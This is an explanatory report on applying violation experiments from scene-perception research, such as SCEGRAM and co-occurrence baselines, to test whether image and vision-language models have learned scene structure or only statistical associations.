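# Testing whether generative models have learned scene structure with violation experiments from perception science

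## What counts as having learned scene structure

People expect to find a pot in a kitchen they have never entered, and they expect it on the stove or in a cupboard, not in the middle of the floor. Such expectations reflect regularities in which objects occur in a scene and where they go, which perception scientists call *scene grammar*. They measure people's knowledge of it with violation experiments, in which they show a scene that breaks one of the regularities and record how the viewer responds. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on generative models, AI systems that produce images, video or text, to find out how much scene structure these models have learned.

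Imagine four photographs of the same kitchen. In the first, a pot is on the stove. In the second, a bar of bath soap is where the pot was. The third shows the pot on the floor, and the fourth shows the soap there.

The first picture is the ordinary scene, the baseline for the others. Soap on the stove is a *semantic violation*, an object that does not belong in the kind of scene shown. Bath soap has no proper place in a kitchen, so the photographer puts it where the pot would go, and only the object's identity is wrong. The pot on the floor is a *syntactic violation*, an object that belongs in the scene but is in the wrong place. Soap on the floor is a *combined violation*. The combined picture is useful because a viewer can miss each violation alone and still notice the two together. Helo and colleagues found this pattern in five- and six-year-olds with developmental language disorder, according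 to Bahn, Türk and colleagues (2025) in *Processing of Scene-Grammar Inconsistencies in Children with Developmental Language Disorder*. The children looked longer at an object only when it was wrong in both ways.

An object can also be more or less out of place. A pot is odd in a bathroom, but odder on a glacier. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), which tests how models name objects in unsuitable scenes, therefore grades its scenes by how closely they relate to the object.

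### Where the line between semantic and syntactic falls

Anyone who reads the literature will meet these words with other meanings. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, distinguished five relations between an object and its setting, and called a relation semantic if a viewer has to know what the object is to see that something is wrong. By that criterion a fire hydrant on top of a mailbox is a semantic violation, just like a fire hydrant in a kitchen. Only physical faults, such as a hydrant hovering above the street, counted as syntactic, because a viewer can see that a thing floats without identifying it. (Even this is not quite clean, as Biederman and colleagues admitted, since birds and balloons float and nobody finds it odd.)

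Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *Differential Electrophysiological Signatures of Semantic and Syntactic Scene Processing*, changed the distinction between scene semantics and scene syntax. They use semantics for what is in the scene and syntax for where it is. They also divide syntactic violations into mild ones, which are physically possible, and extreme ones, in which the object hovers. This report follows their usage from here on.

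| Picture | Biederman and colleagues | Võ and Wolfe | Usage from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath soap on the stove | semantic | semantic | semantic violation |
| Pot on the kitchen floor | semantic | syntactic, mild | syntactic violation (misplaced) |
| Pot floating in the air | syntactic | syntactic, extreme | syntactic violation (floating) |

It helps to check which of the last two rows a study used. Tachmatzidou and Vatakis (2023), in *Attention and schema violations of real world scenes differentially modulate time perception*, report that in their first experiment pictures with syntactic violations seemed to last longer than they did, and pictures with semantic violations seemed shorter. Their syntactic violations were all floating objects, such as a cup in mid-air. It is unknown whether a picture of a cup on the floor would also seem to last longer.

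### Phrases, anchors and diagnostic objects

The psychologist Melissa Võ extends the comparison with grammar to groups of objects. In her framework, which she reviewed in *The meaning and structure of scenes* (2021), a scene divides into *phrases* of objects much as a sentence divides into phrases of words. Each phrase has an *anchor object*, a large and usually fixed thing that predicts which smaller objects are near it and where. For example, a stove anchors a phrase that includes pots and pans, and a bathroom sink anchors one that includes soap and a toothbrush. In a 2024 conference talk, Võ traced this arrangement to people's actions. They keep the toothbrush and toothpaste above the sink because they brush their teeth there.

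There is evidence that people mentally represent this hierarchy. Turini and Võ (2022), in *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, asked people to pick the odd one out of three objects. People treated two objects from the same phrase as more alike than two objects from different phrases of the same room, for written words as well as pictures. Draschkow and Võ (2017), in *Scene grammar shapes the way we interact with objects*, had people furnish empty rooms in virtual reality. Participants tended to handle the large fixed objects first.

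Other results fit this scheme less well. Turini and Võ also derived a measure of anchored co-occurrence from labelled photographs, but it did not predict the similarity judgements. In *Scene semantics affects allocentric spatial coding for action in naturalistic (virtual) environments*, shifting an anchor changed where people remembered a smaller object to be, whether or not the object belonged to that anchor's phrase. Perhaps any large piece of furniture can serve as a landmark. Anchors and phrases describe rooms well, but it is less certain how much people use them in a given task. The absence of phrases in a model therefore does not by itself show that the model falls short of people.

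A *diagnostic object* is one whose presence reveals the category of the scene. A pan suggests a kitchen, as Draschkow and Võ put it, while a wallet could be anywhere. The usual measure is a conditional probability, such as the chance that a picture shows a kitchen given that it contains the object. Many anchors, such as the stove, score high on this measure, but a diagnostic object need not be an anchor, as with a toothbrush in a bathroom.

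Wiesmann and Võ (2023), in *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, cut single objects out of photographs and asked people which of 16 kinds of scene each came from. People were right 73% of the time, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. They also rated how diagnostic each object was and how strong an anchor it was. The two ratings correlated at 0.55, but once the analysis included diagnosticity, the anchor ratings did not significantly improve predictions of correct answers. A further experiment traced diagnosticity to how frequent an object is in a kind of scene and how specific it is to that kind. The distinction between diagnostic and anchor objects matters for testing models because a system can use a stove to identify a kitchen without having any information about where the pot goes.

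### How the models generate

Three kinds of generative model come up in the tests, and a tester can get different things out of each.

A *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, consists of two networks during training. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the second network scores images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator until its images score like photographs. After training, the generator works alone and makes each image in a single pass. In its basic form it takes no photograph as input, so a tester can examine its images or internal activations but cannot directly show it a photograph of a pot on the floor.

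Developers train a *diffusion model* by adding random noise to images and having the network predict the noise, usually with a caption as a guide. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the noise it predicts at each step. Many video generators do the same with a whole stretch of frames. A tester can also use existing pictures, for example by adding noise to the photograph of the misplaced pot and measuring how badly the model predicts that noise. This error, the *denoising loss*, is a stand-in for how improbable the image is under the model. The tester can also use *inpainting*, which means masking the top of the stove and having the model fill it in.

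A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and generates text. One part converts the image into a series of vectors. A language model then processes these together with the question and produces an answer one word or word fragment at a time, each chosen from a probability distribution over possible continuations. The tester can ask what is on the floor or whether anything is out of place, and with many models can also read the probabilities.

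### Structure or association

Scene grammar is itself statistical. *Anchor objects drive realism while diagnostic objects drive categorization* (Kallmayer and Võ, 2024) characterises anchors by how often objects appear together, how far apart they are, how much their positions vary and how they cluster, all of which can be measured in labelled photographs. Learning about kitchens from statistics therefore doesn't count against a model, since people presumably learned the same way. The dispute is over what the model has learned. It may represent which objects belong in a scene, where they go and in relation to what, so that a pot goes on the stove wherever the stove is. Or it may have stored only how often objects appear, how often they appear together (their *co-occurrence*) and where in the picture they usually are. This second, simpler explanation is the *association account*.

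A list of the objects in a scene is enough to reveal some violations. Biederman and colleagues observed that once a viewer has identified a sink, a stove and a frying pan, a fire hydrant is improbable no matter where it stands. Soap on the stove can be detected in the same way, but the pot on the floor cannot, because that picture contains the same objects as the ordinary kitchen. The world is more than a "bag of objects", as Hafri and Firestone put it in *The Perception of Relations*, and human vision is also sensitive to the relations between objects. In *Spatial context in recognition*, Bar and Ullman (1996) found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects stood in proper spatial relations to one another.

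A model that reacts to the misplaced pot may still not represent relations, because it could have stored only where pots typically appear in the picture. If most pots in the training photographs sit halfway up the frame, a pot near the bottom edge is unusual with or without a stove. The two explanations overlap in the vertical direction, where anchors are most informative, because height in the room usually goes with height in the picture. Turini and Võ report that Boettcher, Draschkow and colleagues, in *Anchoring visual search in scenes*, found that an anchor predicts whether a smaller object is above or below it much better than whether it is to the left or right. To tell the explanations apart, a tester needs kitchens where the stove is somewhere unexpected, and has to check whether the model's favoured place for the pot moves with the stove.

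A convincing picture of a kitchen does not show that the model has learned scene structure. Kallmayer and Võ had people sort 150 photographs of rooms from 150 rooms generated by GANs. After a 50-millisecond glimpse, people did little better than chance. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting, was 0.6. At 500 milliseconds it was 0.92. Rooms with strong anchors looked more real, while diagnostic objects helped people name the room. So a generated room can have enough of the right furniture to pass at a glance and still be visibly wrong. Kallmayer and Võ deliberately used GANs that make flawed images, and newer generators produce far more convincing ones. But a model should put a pot on a stove whether it represents the relation between them or reproduces the most common arrangement in its training data.

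A model's apparent failure to draw nonsense isn't decisive evidence that it has learned scene structure either. *HiddenObjects* (2026) reports that early GAN-based editing tools resisted putting doors in the sky. This may reflect learned structure, but photographs hardly ever show a door surrounded by sky, so the association account predicts the same resistance. *HiddenObjects* also notes that diffusion models can inpaint objects in sensible places but sometimes put them in wrong ones. That inconsistency is a reason to distrust any handful of chosen examples.

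An image of a pot on a stove is also weak evidence of learned scene structure if the prompt was "a pot on the stove", because the prompt supplied the relation. *LINA* (2025) separates layouts that the prompt states from layouts that it leaves to physics, such as iron lying under the surface of water, and finds that diffusion models fail on the unstated kind. Asking for a kitchen with a pot in it is therefore a better test than specifying where the pot should be.

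### The logic of a violation test

A violation test uses a comparison rather than a single impressive picture. The tester first makes a *matched pair*, two images or videos that are alike except that one contains a violation. For example, one image could show a kitchen with a pot on the stove, and the other the same kitchen with the pot on the floor. The light, the camera and everything else must be the same in both.

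The experimenter then measures the response to each member of the pair, which might be how long a person looks at the object, or a model's denoising loss, answer to a question or pattern of internal activations. *Scene Grammar in Human and Machine Recognition of Objects and Scenes* (Bayat, Koh and colleagues, 2018) examines both the eye movements of twenty people looking for inconsistent objects and the effect of scene violations on networks trained to recognise objects and scenes. The relevant result is the difference between the two responses in a pair. If a model shows no difference, it may lack the regularity, or the measure may be too coarse to detect it.

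If there is a difference, the tester still has to rule out causes other than the violation, and this third step takes the most work. Soap may be harder for a model to predict than a pot in any setting. To check this, the tester can also photograph both objects in a bathroom, where the soap belongs and the pot does not. The difference should then reverse if it comes from how well each object fits the scene, but not if soap is harder to predict everywhere. The model may also be reacting to false shadows and edges around an object pasted into a photograph.

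If the pictures pass all such checks, the model has responded to the violation. Association could still explain the response, because stored co-occurrences and typical positions would also make a misplaced pot improbable. Testing this requires building an *association baseline*, a simple predictor that uses only such statistics, and checking whether the model's responses differ from its predictions.

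## How violation experiments are run on people

Much of the method comes from a 1982 experiment in which Biederman and colleagues drew 42 objects on clear sheets and laid them over 17 backgrounds, such as a kitchen, a farm and a city street. This gave them 247 scenes. The object was where it should be in 42 of them and violated at least one of five relations in the other 205.

| Relation | How a fire hydrant violates it | Detectability (d′) | Võ and Wolfe's term |
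|---|---|---|---|
| None violated | It stands on the pavement | 1.70 | ordinary scene |
| Interposition | The building behind it shows through | 1.77 | none |
| Support | It floats | 1.24 | extreme syntactic violation |
| Probability | It is in a kitchen | 1.42 | semantic violation |
| Position | It is on top of a mailbox | 1.05 | mild syntactic violation |
| Size | It is bigger than a building | 0.61 | none |

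Ninety-six students took part. On each trial the student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, which is long enough to take in a good deal but too short for a second look. A pattern of random lines then replaced the scene, with a dot marking where an object had been. The student said, yes or no, whether that object was the one named.

Students missed the named object 24.9% of the time when it was in its ordinary place and 45.0% of the time when it violated a relation. Misses alone are ambiguous, since they also rise if people become more reluctant to say yes. Biederman and colleagues therefore also calculated d′, a measure of how well people can tell the object's presence from its absence:

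d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the proportion of yes answers when the object was at the dot, F is the proportion of false alarms (yes answers when it was not), and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that people cannot tell whether the object was at the dot. On average, d′ fell from 1.62 with no violation to 1.14 with one, 0.78 with two and 0.54 with three. The values in the table differ a little because they are corrected for the object's size, its distance from the centre of gaze and how well it was camouflaged. The trend has exceptions. For example, an object that was only the wrong size was harder to detect than one that was also improbable and floating.

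The comparison between probability and position matters most for scene structure. If people identified the objects in a scene before working out their arrangement, a hydrant in a kitchen should have caused more trouble than a hydrant on a mailbox. It did not, so people apparently get some information about arrangement from a single glance, though remembering where objects typically appear might be enough to provide it.

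A violation also made only the violating object harder to detect. A sofa floating over a street did not make the hydrant on the pavement any harder to detect. Biederman and colleagues called objects like the hydrant innocent bystanders, and used them to show that viewers still recognised the scene as a street.

In a second experiment, 48 people knew in advance which object to judge and where it would be, and only had to say whether anything was wrong with it. They caught 88% of the violations and gave false alarms on 10.3% of the ordinary scenes. They were quicker and more accurate when a floating object was also improbable or the wrong size than when it only floated. This counts against the idea that people check the physics of a scene first and its meaning afterwards.

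### Could the viewers have been guessing?

Suppose a viewer reads "fire hydrant", glimpses a kitchen and cannot make out the object at the dot. The viewer says no because kitchens don't have hydrants. If a hydrant was there, the answer counts as a miss, even though the viewer may have seen it just as well as they would have in a street scene.

Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson pressed this objection in 1998. The d′ measure is supposed to correct for guessing, because a viewer who is reluctant to say yes will also make fewer false alarms. But this works only if the false alarms come from the same situation, here the words "fire hydrant" followed by a kitchen without one. The 1982 experiment mixed situations. When a hydrant was in the kitchen, the name was always improbable for the scene, but only 30% of the trials that could produce a false alarm had an improbable name. When Hollingworth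 and Henderson measured false alarms with the same name and the same scene, the advantage for objects that belonged there disappeared. There was also no advantage when viewers had to choose between two names that suited the scene equally well.

Biederman and colleagues had anticipated part of this. If viewers said no whenever something looked wrong at the dot, they should have made fewer false alarms when the object there was out of place. They made slightly more, by 2.7 percentage points. This is good evidence against the suggestion that viewers ruled out a hydrant because the dot was in mid-air. It does not rule out guesses based on the name and the scene. Viewers made fewer false alarms to improbable names, which Biederman and colleagues conceded could be guessing. The objection therefore most weakens the results for semantic violations. It applies less to a hydrant on a mailbox, because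 "fire hydrant" is still a likely name for something in a street.

Another reply is to have people name what they saw instead of answering a yes-or-no question. Wu, Wick and Pomplun (2014), in *Guidance of visual attention by semantic information in real-world scenes*, describe an experiment in which people saw photographs for 80 milliseconds. People named both the object and the setting more accurately when the object suited the setting.

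But people can guess names too. Someone who sees a blur in a kitchen may say "pot" and often be right. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* (2021) offers a partial check because it also tests objects on scrambled backgrounds that show no recognisable scene. If people guess from the scene, they should be more accurate than on scrambled backgrounds when the object belongs and less accurate when it doesn't. Accuracy fell for objects that didn't belong but did not improve significantly for those that did. The lack of a significant improvement doesn't prove that nobody guessed, and an earlier experiment that Biederman and colleagues cite did find a slight improvement. A more convincing reply to the guessing objection needs a measure that doesn't depend on the viewer's answer.

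### Two kinds of brain response

Electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltage changes while a person looks at a picture. Averaging the recordings over many pictures leaves the brain's response to them. Researchers name the parts of this response by their direction and approximate timing. The N400 is a negative shift about 400 milliseconds after the picture appears, and the P600 is a positive shift at about 600 milliseconds. In reading, a word that makes no sense in its sentence produces an N400, while faulty sentence structure produces a P600.

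Võ and Wolfe tested whether scenes produce the same division. They report in *Differential Electrophysiological Signatures of Semantic and Syntactic Scene Processing* that semantic violations produced a negative shift spanning the N400 and a slightly earlier component, the N300. Mild syntactic violations produced a late positive shift resembling the P600. Extreme ones, such as a hovering beer bottle, produced an N300 but no P600.

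The two signatures together show that the brain registers more than how odd a picture is. The misplaced objects produced a late response that the floating ones did not, whereas a difference in oddness alone would only have made the same response weaker or stronger. Tachmatzidou and Vatakis's finding that the two kinds of violation had opposite effects on perceived time also supports this. To seem as long as a picture shown for 500 milliseconds, one with a floating object had to be on screen for only about 464 milliseconds, and one with a semantic violation for about 522. However, they used only three scenes, and the semantic effect varied a good deal among them.

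None of this refutes the association account, since co-occurrences and typical positions, stored separately, could also produce two kinds of response.

The semantic signature may require very little scene structure. In a second experiment, *The role of contextual materials in object recognition* placed objects on close-ups of materials, such as bathroom tiles, with no other objects and no layout. Unsuitable materials produced N300 and N400 responses about as large as those produced by unsuitable scenes. Surface texture also carries information about the kind of scene. In *The role of scene summary statistics in object recognition*, Lauer, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) turned photographs into textures that kept many of their visual statistics but not their layout. People categorised these textures better than images that matched the photographs only in colour.

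The response to syntactic violations, in which an object is in the wrong place, is less settled. *Semantic object processing is modulated by prior scene context* (2023) found a difference between suitable and unsuitable objects after about 600 milliseconds, and notes that late effects change with the viewer's task. A late response is therefore not a reliable sign that an object is in the wrong place.

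Researchers also disagree about what the early responses reflect. On one account, they reflect difficulty identifying the object. The viewer grasps the kind of scene almost at once and matches what they see against the objects they expect, so soap on a stove is harder to recognise. Võ and Wolfe interpret the N300 to floating objects as a sign of perceptual difficulty. On the other account, people recognise the soap as usual and then have trouble fitting it into the kitchen.

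The experiments with materials favour the second account, though not decisively. Unsuitable materials produced a full-sized brain response but only a marginal, non-significant drop in naming accuracy. If the response simply measured how hard an object is to identify, we would expect accuracy to fall clearly too, but naming may be too crude a test to detect a small difficulty. Coco, Nuthmann and Dimigen recorded eye movements and brain responses together while people looked around scenes freely. An unsuitable object changed neither the brain response to the scene's first appearance nor the chance that the eyes went straight to the object, which limits how early any effect can begin in free viewing.

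### SCEGRAM

Võ and Wolfe's photographs had a weakness. Each scene contained either a mild or an extreme syntactic violation, never both, so differences between the scenes could contribute to differences between the responses. Öhlschläger and Võ (2016), in *SCEGRAM*, built an image set that avoids this. They photographed 62 indoor scenes in six versions each:

| | In a suitable place | Misplaced | Floating |
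|---|---|---|---|
| Object belongs in the scene | toilet paper on its holder | toilet paper on the toilet lid | toilet paper in mid-air |
| Object does not belong | cup on the toilet-paper holder | cup on the toilet lid | cup in mid-air |

The set has 372 photographs that contain an object, each with a companion photograph without it. It also includes a picture of every object alone on a white background.

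The scenes come in pairs that share their objects. The cup that is out of place in the bathroom also appears in a kitchen, where it belongs, and the toilet paper appears in both rooms as well. Öhlschläger and Võ chose the two objects in each pair to be similar in shape, colour and size. The pairing lets a tester cancel out whatever is peculiar to one object or one room. If R is the response to a picture, the effect of the semantic violation is

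[R(cup in bathroom) + R(paper in kitchen)] − [R(cup in kitchen) + R(paper in bathroom)]

Each object and each room appears once on either side of the minus sign.

Syntactic violations are harder to isolate because moving the toilet paper also changes which part of the picture it covers. The cup can serve as a control because it has no proper place in a bathroom, so moving it from the holder to the lid changes its location without breaking a rule. A tester can then subtract the effect of moving the cup from the effect of moving the toilet paper. The correction is approximate, since even a cup may be less surprising in some parts of a bathroom than in others.

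Öhlschläger and Võ photographed the scenes with the camera on a tripod. They hung the floating objects from a stick with transparent cord, so the editing consisted mostly of removing visible cord. They then checked whether the objects stood out more in some versions than in others, using a computer model of visual salience. The model uses brightness, colour, contrast and the orientation of edges to predict where the eyes will land. Salience did not differ significantly among the six versions, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were about 83 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one.

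Such checks matter because visual artefacts can be mistaken for effects of meaning. In a well-known experiment from 1978, people looked sooner at an octopus in a farmyard than at a tractor. Other experiments, including one that used computer-rendered scenes to control visual cues, have not found this effect. Wu and colleagues suggest that odd lighting, shading or edges may have drawn people's eyes in the earlier studies. Öhlschläger and Võ add that the farmyard drawing was mostly white space, where an octopus would stand out anyway.

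To validate the set, 12 students rated how well each object fitted its scene, from 1 for consistent to 6 for inconsistent. They rated every kind of violation as less consistent than the ordinary scene, and semantic violations as less consistent than either kind of syntactic violation alone. Surprisingly, they did not rate floating objects as significantly less consistent than misplaced ones. One participant reported imagining a hand holding the object up. Öhlschläger and Võ advise anyone using the pictures to collect new ratings.

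They also recorded people's eye movements during seven seconds of free viewing and found that people looked longer at objects that violated a rule. The differences were large by the usual standard, at 1.64 standard deviations for semantic violations, 1.12 for misplaced objects and 1.65 for floating ones. But the groups were small, with 15 people for the semantic violations and 7 for each of the others. Researchers have since made further image sets, such as VISIONS, and have used SCEGRAM to test a graph model of scenes.

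These viewers had no question to answer, so guessing cannot explain why they looked longer, but interest can. Biederman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people's first look at an improbable object lasted 650 milliseconds, 350 milliseconds longer than their first look at a likely one. They argue that recognising the object cannot take that much longer, because people can detect improbable objects from far shorter exposures. Most of the extra looking probably happens after the viewer knows what the object is.

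### Handling and searching for objects

Scene grammar also affects what people do with objects. Draschkow and Võ had participants arrange 15 objects in each virtual room, either sensibly or deliberately against the rules. Participants held small movable objects longer when placing them against the rules. The estimated difference was 0.163 on the scale of the statistical model. For large fixed objects, it was 0.022 and not significant. This is weak evidence about perception, because thinking of a wrong place for a toaster may take longer than putting it on the counter.

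In their second experiment, participants searched for objects in rooms that they or other people had arranged, and found them faster in the sensible rooms. This time the difference was larger for large objects (0.358) than for small ones (0.185). So people needed little extra time to put a fridge in the wrong place, but a good deal more to find it there. Two measures of the same violation can rank objects in opposite orders, which is a reason to use more than one.

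### What carries over to models

The same picture design, with matched pairs and objects swapped between rooms, can be used to test models almost unchanged. It is also useful to measure the model's response to "innocent bystanders", the normal objects in a scene where something else is out of place. If a misplaced pot changes a model's response to every part of the kitchen, the model may be reacting to a general disturbance in the image.

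Graded violations can also be used to test models, provided that the grades come from people's ratings of the same pictures. The SCEGRAM ratings show that a tester cannot assume a floating pot is a worse violation than a pot on the floor.

The guessing objection also applies to models. If a vision-language model is asked whether there is a hydrant in a kitchen that contains one and answers no, it may have failed to see the hydrant, or it may have relied on the fact that kitchens rarely contain one. The remedy is to ask the same question about the same kitchen without the hydrant, as Hollingworth and Henderson did. The dispute about identification applies to models too, because a model that mistakes the soap for a sponge has not noticed that soap is out of place.

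Reaction time is not a useful measure for generative models. A GAN or diffusion model normally takes as long to process a strange kitchen as an ordinary one because the number of steps is fixed in advance, and a vision-language model's response time depends largely on the length of its answer. Gaze has no direct equivalent in these models either. People look longer at the misplaced pot because they can see fine detail in only one small region at a time, whereas these models typically process all parts of an image together.

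A model could show separate signatures for different violations, but detecting them requires at least two measures that can vary independently, such as which object the model fills in on the stove and where it puts a pot when the prompt doesn't specify a location. A single total, such as the denoising loss for a whole image, can show that one violation produces a larger response than another, but not that the two differ in kind.

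## What learned associations alone would predict

An association baseline is a useful comparison only if it is strong. If the baseline includes only how common pots are, almost any response a model gives to a misplaced pot will look like evidence that it has learned scene structure. Testers can avoid this by building several baselines, each with one more kind of statistic than the last, and finding out how many kinds it takes to reproduce the model's responses.

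The statistics come from pictures in which someone has named and outlined the objects. *Statistics of high-level scene context* (Greene, 2013) used 48,167 objects that four people had labelled in 3,499 photographs of 16 kinds of scene. Only counters, stoves and cabinets were more informative than pots about whether a photograph shows a kitchen.

### Frequency and co-occurrence

The weakest baseline is object frequency. It predicts a larger response to an octopus than to a pot in any room, because octopuses are rarer. If the out-of-place objects are always exotic, this difference can be mistaken for a semantic effect. Swapping objects between rooms, as SCEGRAM does, cancels any effect of frequency.

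Without the swap, even the direction of a frequency effect is uncertain. In *The structure of the visual world in the human mind*, Turini (2022) had people judge whether a word and a picture meant the same thing. They did better with concepts that appear often in film subtitles, but worse with objects that appear often in photographs.

A stronger baseline uses the co-occurrence of objects and scenes. The usual measure is *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI, which compares how often two things appear together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

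PMI(pot, kitchen) = ln [ p(pot and kitchen) / (p(pot) × p(kitchen)) ]

A PMI of zero means that pots and kitchens appear together as often as they would by chance. A positive value means they appear together more often than that, and a negative value means less often.

In an invented collection of 1,000 kitchen pictures and 1,000 bathroom pictures, pots appear in 600 of the kitchens and 5 of the bathrooms. The proportion of all pictures showing a kitchen with a pot is 0.3. Pots appear in 0.3025 of all pictures and half the pictures are kitchens, so the proportion expected by chance is about 0.151. The PMI of pot and kitchen is therefore ln(0.3/0.151), or about 0.7. The same calculation for pot and bathroom gives about −4.1.

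The two PMIs differ by about 4.8. The overall frequency of pots cancels out in the subtraction, so the difference is the logarithm of how many times more common pots are in kitchens than in bathrooms, ln(600/5) = ln(120). Co-occurrence alone thus predicts a large semantic effect when the pot moves to the bathroom.

It also predicts how the effect varies from object to object. If towels appear in 800 of the bathrooms and 400 of the kitchens, the difference is only ln(2), or about 0.7, so a towel in a kitchen should produce about a seventh of the pot's effect. If a model's semantic effects follow this order across many objects, a tester has no reason to seek an explanation other than co-occurrence.

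Rare objects are hard to score because some of their counts are zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In Greene's photographs, 22.7% of the object names appeared only once, and 91% of the possible pairs of objects never appeared together. Turini and Võ added one to each count before taking the logarithm, which makes the score possible to calculate but not reliable. The invented pot, for example, scores 4.6 this way, but it would score 6.4 if the labellers had overlooked the five bathroom pots.

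Scene categories only crudely summarise what is in a picture, so the next baseline uses the other objects. The tester adds up the PMI of the pot with the stove, the sink, the fridge and so on. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) uses this sum to find the absent object most expected in a picture. Vision-language models recognised objects less accurately when asked about such an object than when asked about a random absent one.

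The sum counts the same evidence several times. Stoves and fridges often appear together, so a fridge adds little once a stove has indicated a kitchen. The sum also cannot handle pairs of objects that never appeared together. *Deriving Visual Semantics from Spatial Context* (2020) describes an alternative that gives each object a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the objects that appear around it. A wok and a saucepan appear near similar objects and get similar embeddings, so the baseline can make a sensible prediction for a wok on a stove even if no labelled photograph contains one.

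### Do real models depend on co-occurrence?

Some models clearly rely on learned associations. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (Qu and Xie, 2025) studied CLIP, a system that scores how well an image matches a caption and that many vision-language models use to process images. For a version trained on 400 million public images with captions, Qu and Xie calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of pairs of words in the captions, which measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. They also generated 200,000 images, each combining a target object with something else. The higher the pair's PMI, the more often CLIP identified the target (r = 0.97). Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%.

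An image generator might draw unusual pairs badly, which would produce the same result. So Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of objects into real photographs. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, and the gap was 10 points. Because they pasted the objects at random locations, typical position cannot explain the gap, which is a semantic effect of the kind that co-occurrence predicts.

Larger versions of CLIP did only slightly better on the generated images, with a gap of 13.4 points for the largest and 14.8 for the smallest. Further training on pasted pictures cut the gap on new pasted pictures to 1 point but barely changed the correlation on the generated ones. A model that does well on one set of improbable pictures will therefore not necessarily do well on another.

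For models that answer questions, testers can also easily get a baseline by removing the image. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced the images with noise and found that models still averaged over 95% on questions about ordinary scenes, but did far worse on questions about counterintuitive ones. Without this check, a tester could conclude that a model saw the pot on the stove when the wording of the question was enough to produce the answer.

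### Where the pot is

Moving the pot from the stove to the floor changes no frequency, co-occurrence count or embedding, unless the pot hides or uncovers something. Every baseline so far therefore predicts a syntactic effect of zero. This makes syntactic violations much more useful than semantic ones for testing structure, though a model could still learn statistics about where objects usually appear.

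Suppose 420 of the 600 kitchen pots are in the middle third of the picture, 150 in the top third and 30 in the bottom third. Moving the pot from the stove in the middle to the floor at the bottom puts it where pots are 14 times less common. A baseline of typical positions in the frame therefore predicts a syntactic effect of ln(14), or about 2.6. It predicts no effect for a pot that floats beside the stove at the usual height, because it is still in the middle third.

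Real predictions for cookware may be weaker than in this example. Pans were among the ten objects whose position varied most in Greene's photographs, while carpets and ceilings were among the most fixed. Greene also tested whether position helps a simple classifier identify the kind of scene. The classifier was right 92% of the time when given only a list of objects, and 89.6% of the time when also given the quarter of the picture each object was in. Position can still be useful as a baseline. Most objects appear in about the same part of the picture in every kind of room, so their position does little to identify the room, but it may help a lot in detecting that a pot is out of place.

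The strongest baseline uses an object's position relative to another object. If 320 pots in the invented kitchens are on the stove and 4 are on the floor in front of it, the predicted effect of moving the pot is ln(320/4), about 4.4. A tester can get such counts from labelled photographs by adapting a procedure that Turini and Võ used. They grouped the objects in each photograph by location, treated the largest object in each group as the anchor, and counted how often a smaller object was in its group. A test of misplacement would also need to record whether the smaller object was above or below the anchor. The counts would still be imperfect, because in a flat photograph a pot on a shelf behind the stove can look much like a pot on the stove.

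It is debatable whether this last baseline still belongs to the association account. A predictor that encodes where a pot usually sits relative to a stove includes a relation, as well as which objects appear together and where each usually appears in the frame. But it may encode that relation as an isolated fact about pots and stoves that doesn't extend to other cookware. It is best to treat this baseline as a separate possibility and test for it.

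### Tests on which the explanations disagree

The table lists which explanations predict a response to each change to a scene with a familiar pot on a stove in the usual place. "General structure" means a representation of what goes on a stove that extends to new objects and layouts.

| Change | Co-occurrence | Position in the frame | Position relative to the stove | General structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
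| Pot moves to the floor | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Pot floats beside the stove at the usual height | no | no | yes | yes |
| Stove is somewhere unusual, with the pot on it | no | yes | no | no |
| Unfamiliar pan is on the floor instead of the stove | no | no | no | yes |

One test moves the anchor object, such as a stove top placed temporarily on the floor during building work. A pot on the stove top is then near the bottom of the picture, where pots are rare, but it is still where a pot belongs. The tester tries pots in various positions and finds the most expected position according to the model's responses. The distance this position moves is then divided by the distance the stove top moved. A result near 1 means the expected position moves with the stove top, and a result near 0 means it is tied to the frame.

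Pots can appear almost anywhere from left to right, so the frame baseline makes no firm prediction about a sideways move. Such a move mainly shows whether the stove matters at all. The two explanations make conflicting predictions about a vertical move.

An experiment on people illustrates why a result near 1 needs a further check. In *Spatial proximity and scene grammar* (Baltaretu, Võ and Fiehler, 2026), 30 people in virtual reality saw three small objects on or in a large one, such as pans on a stove or cheese on a stove. The small objects vanished, and on most trials one of the large objects in the room moved 7.5 centimetres without the participant noticing. When people then put a small object back, their placement shifted with a large object that had moved if it was nearby, but not if it was distant. As in the earlier experiment with shifted anchors, it made no difference whether the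 small and large objects belonged together. The data were about 18 times as probable if there was no such difference as if there was one.

This was a memory task, so people may still expect pans rather than cheese on a stove they have never seen. But it shows that following an anchor can just reflect using the nearest landmark. So a tester should also move a fridge that is equally close to the pot. If the pot's expected position follows the stove but not the fridge, the model has information specific to pots and stoves. If it follows both, proximity is enough to explain the result.

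**Using a new object.** A model that places the pot wherever the stove is may have learned only an isolated fact about pots. To find out, the tester needs an object that never appeared with a stove in the training data, such as a newly designed pan. Pairwise counts have no data on that object, so they predict no preference between stove and floor. A model that has learned general scene structure should still treat the stove as the better place.

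It is hard to be sure that an object is new, because a pair missing from a few thousand labelled photographs can still be common among hundreds of millions of training images. Searching the captions, as Qu and Xie did, is better but misses whatever the captions leave out, so an invented object is safest. Even then, a baseline built on embeddings or appearance could treat the new pan as a pot because it looks like one. A toy drum of the same size and shape is a useful control. If the model also prefers the drum on the stove, it is probably responding to the shape.

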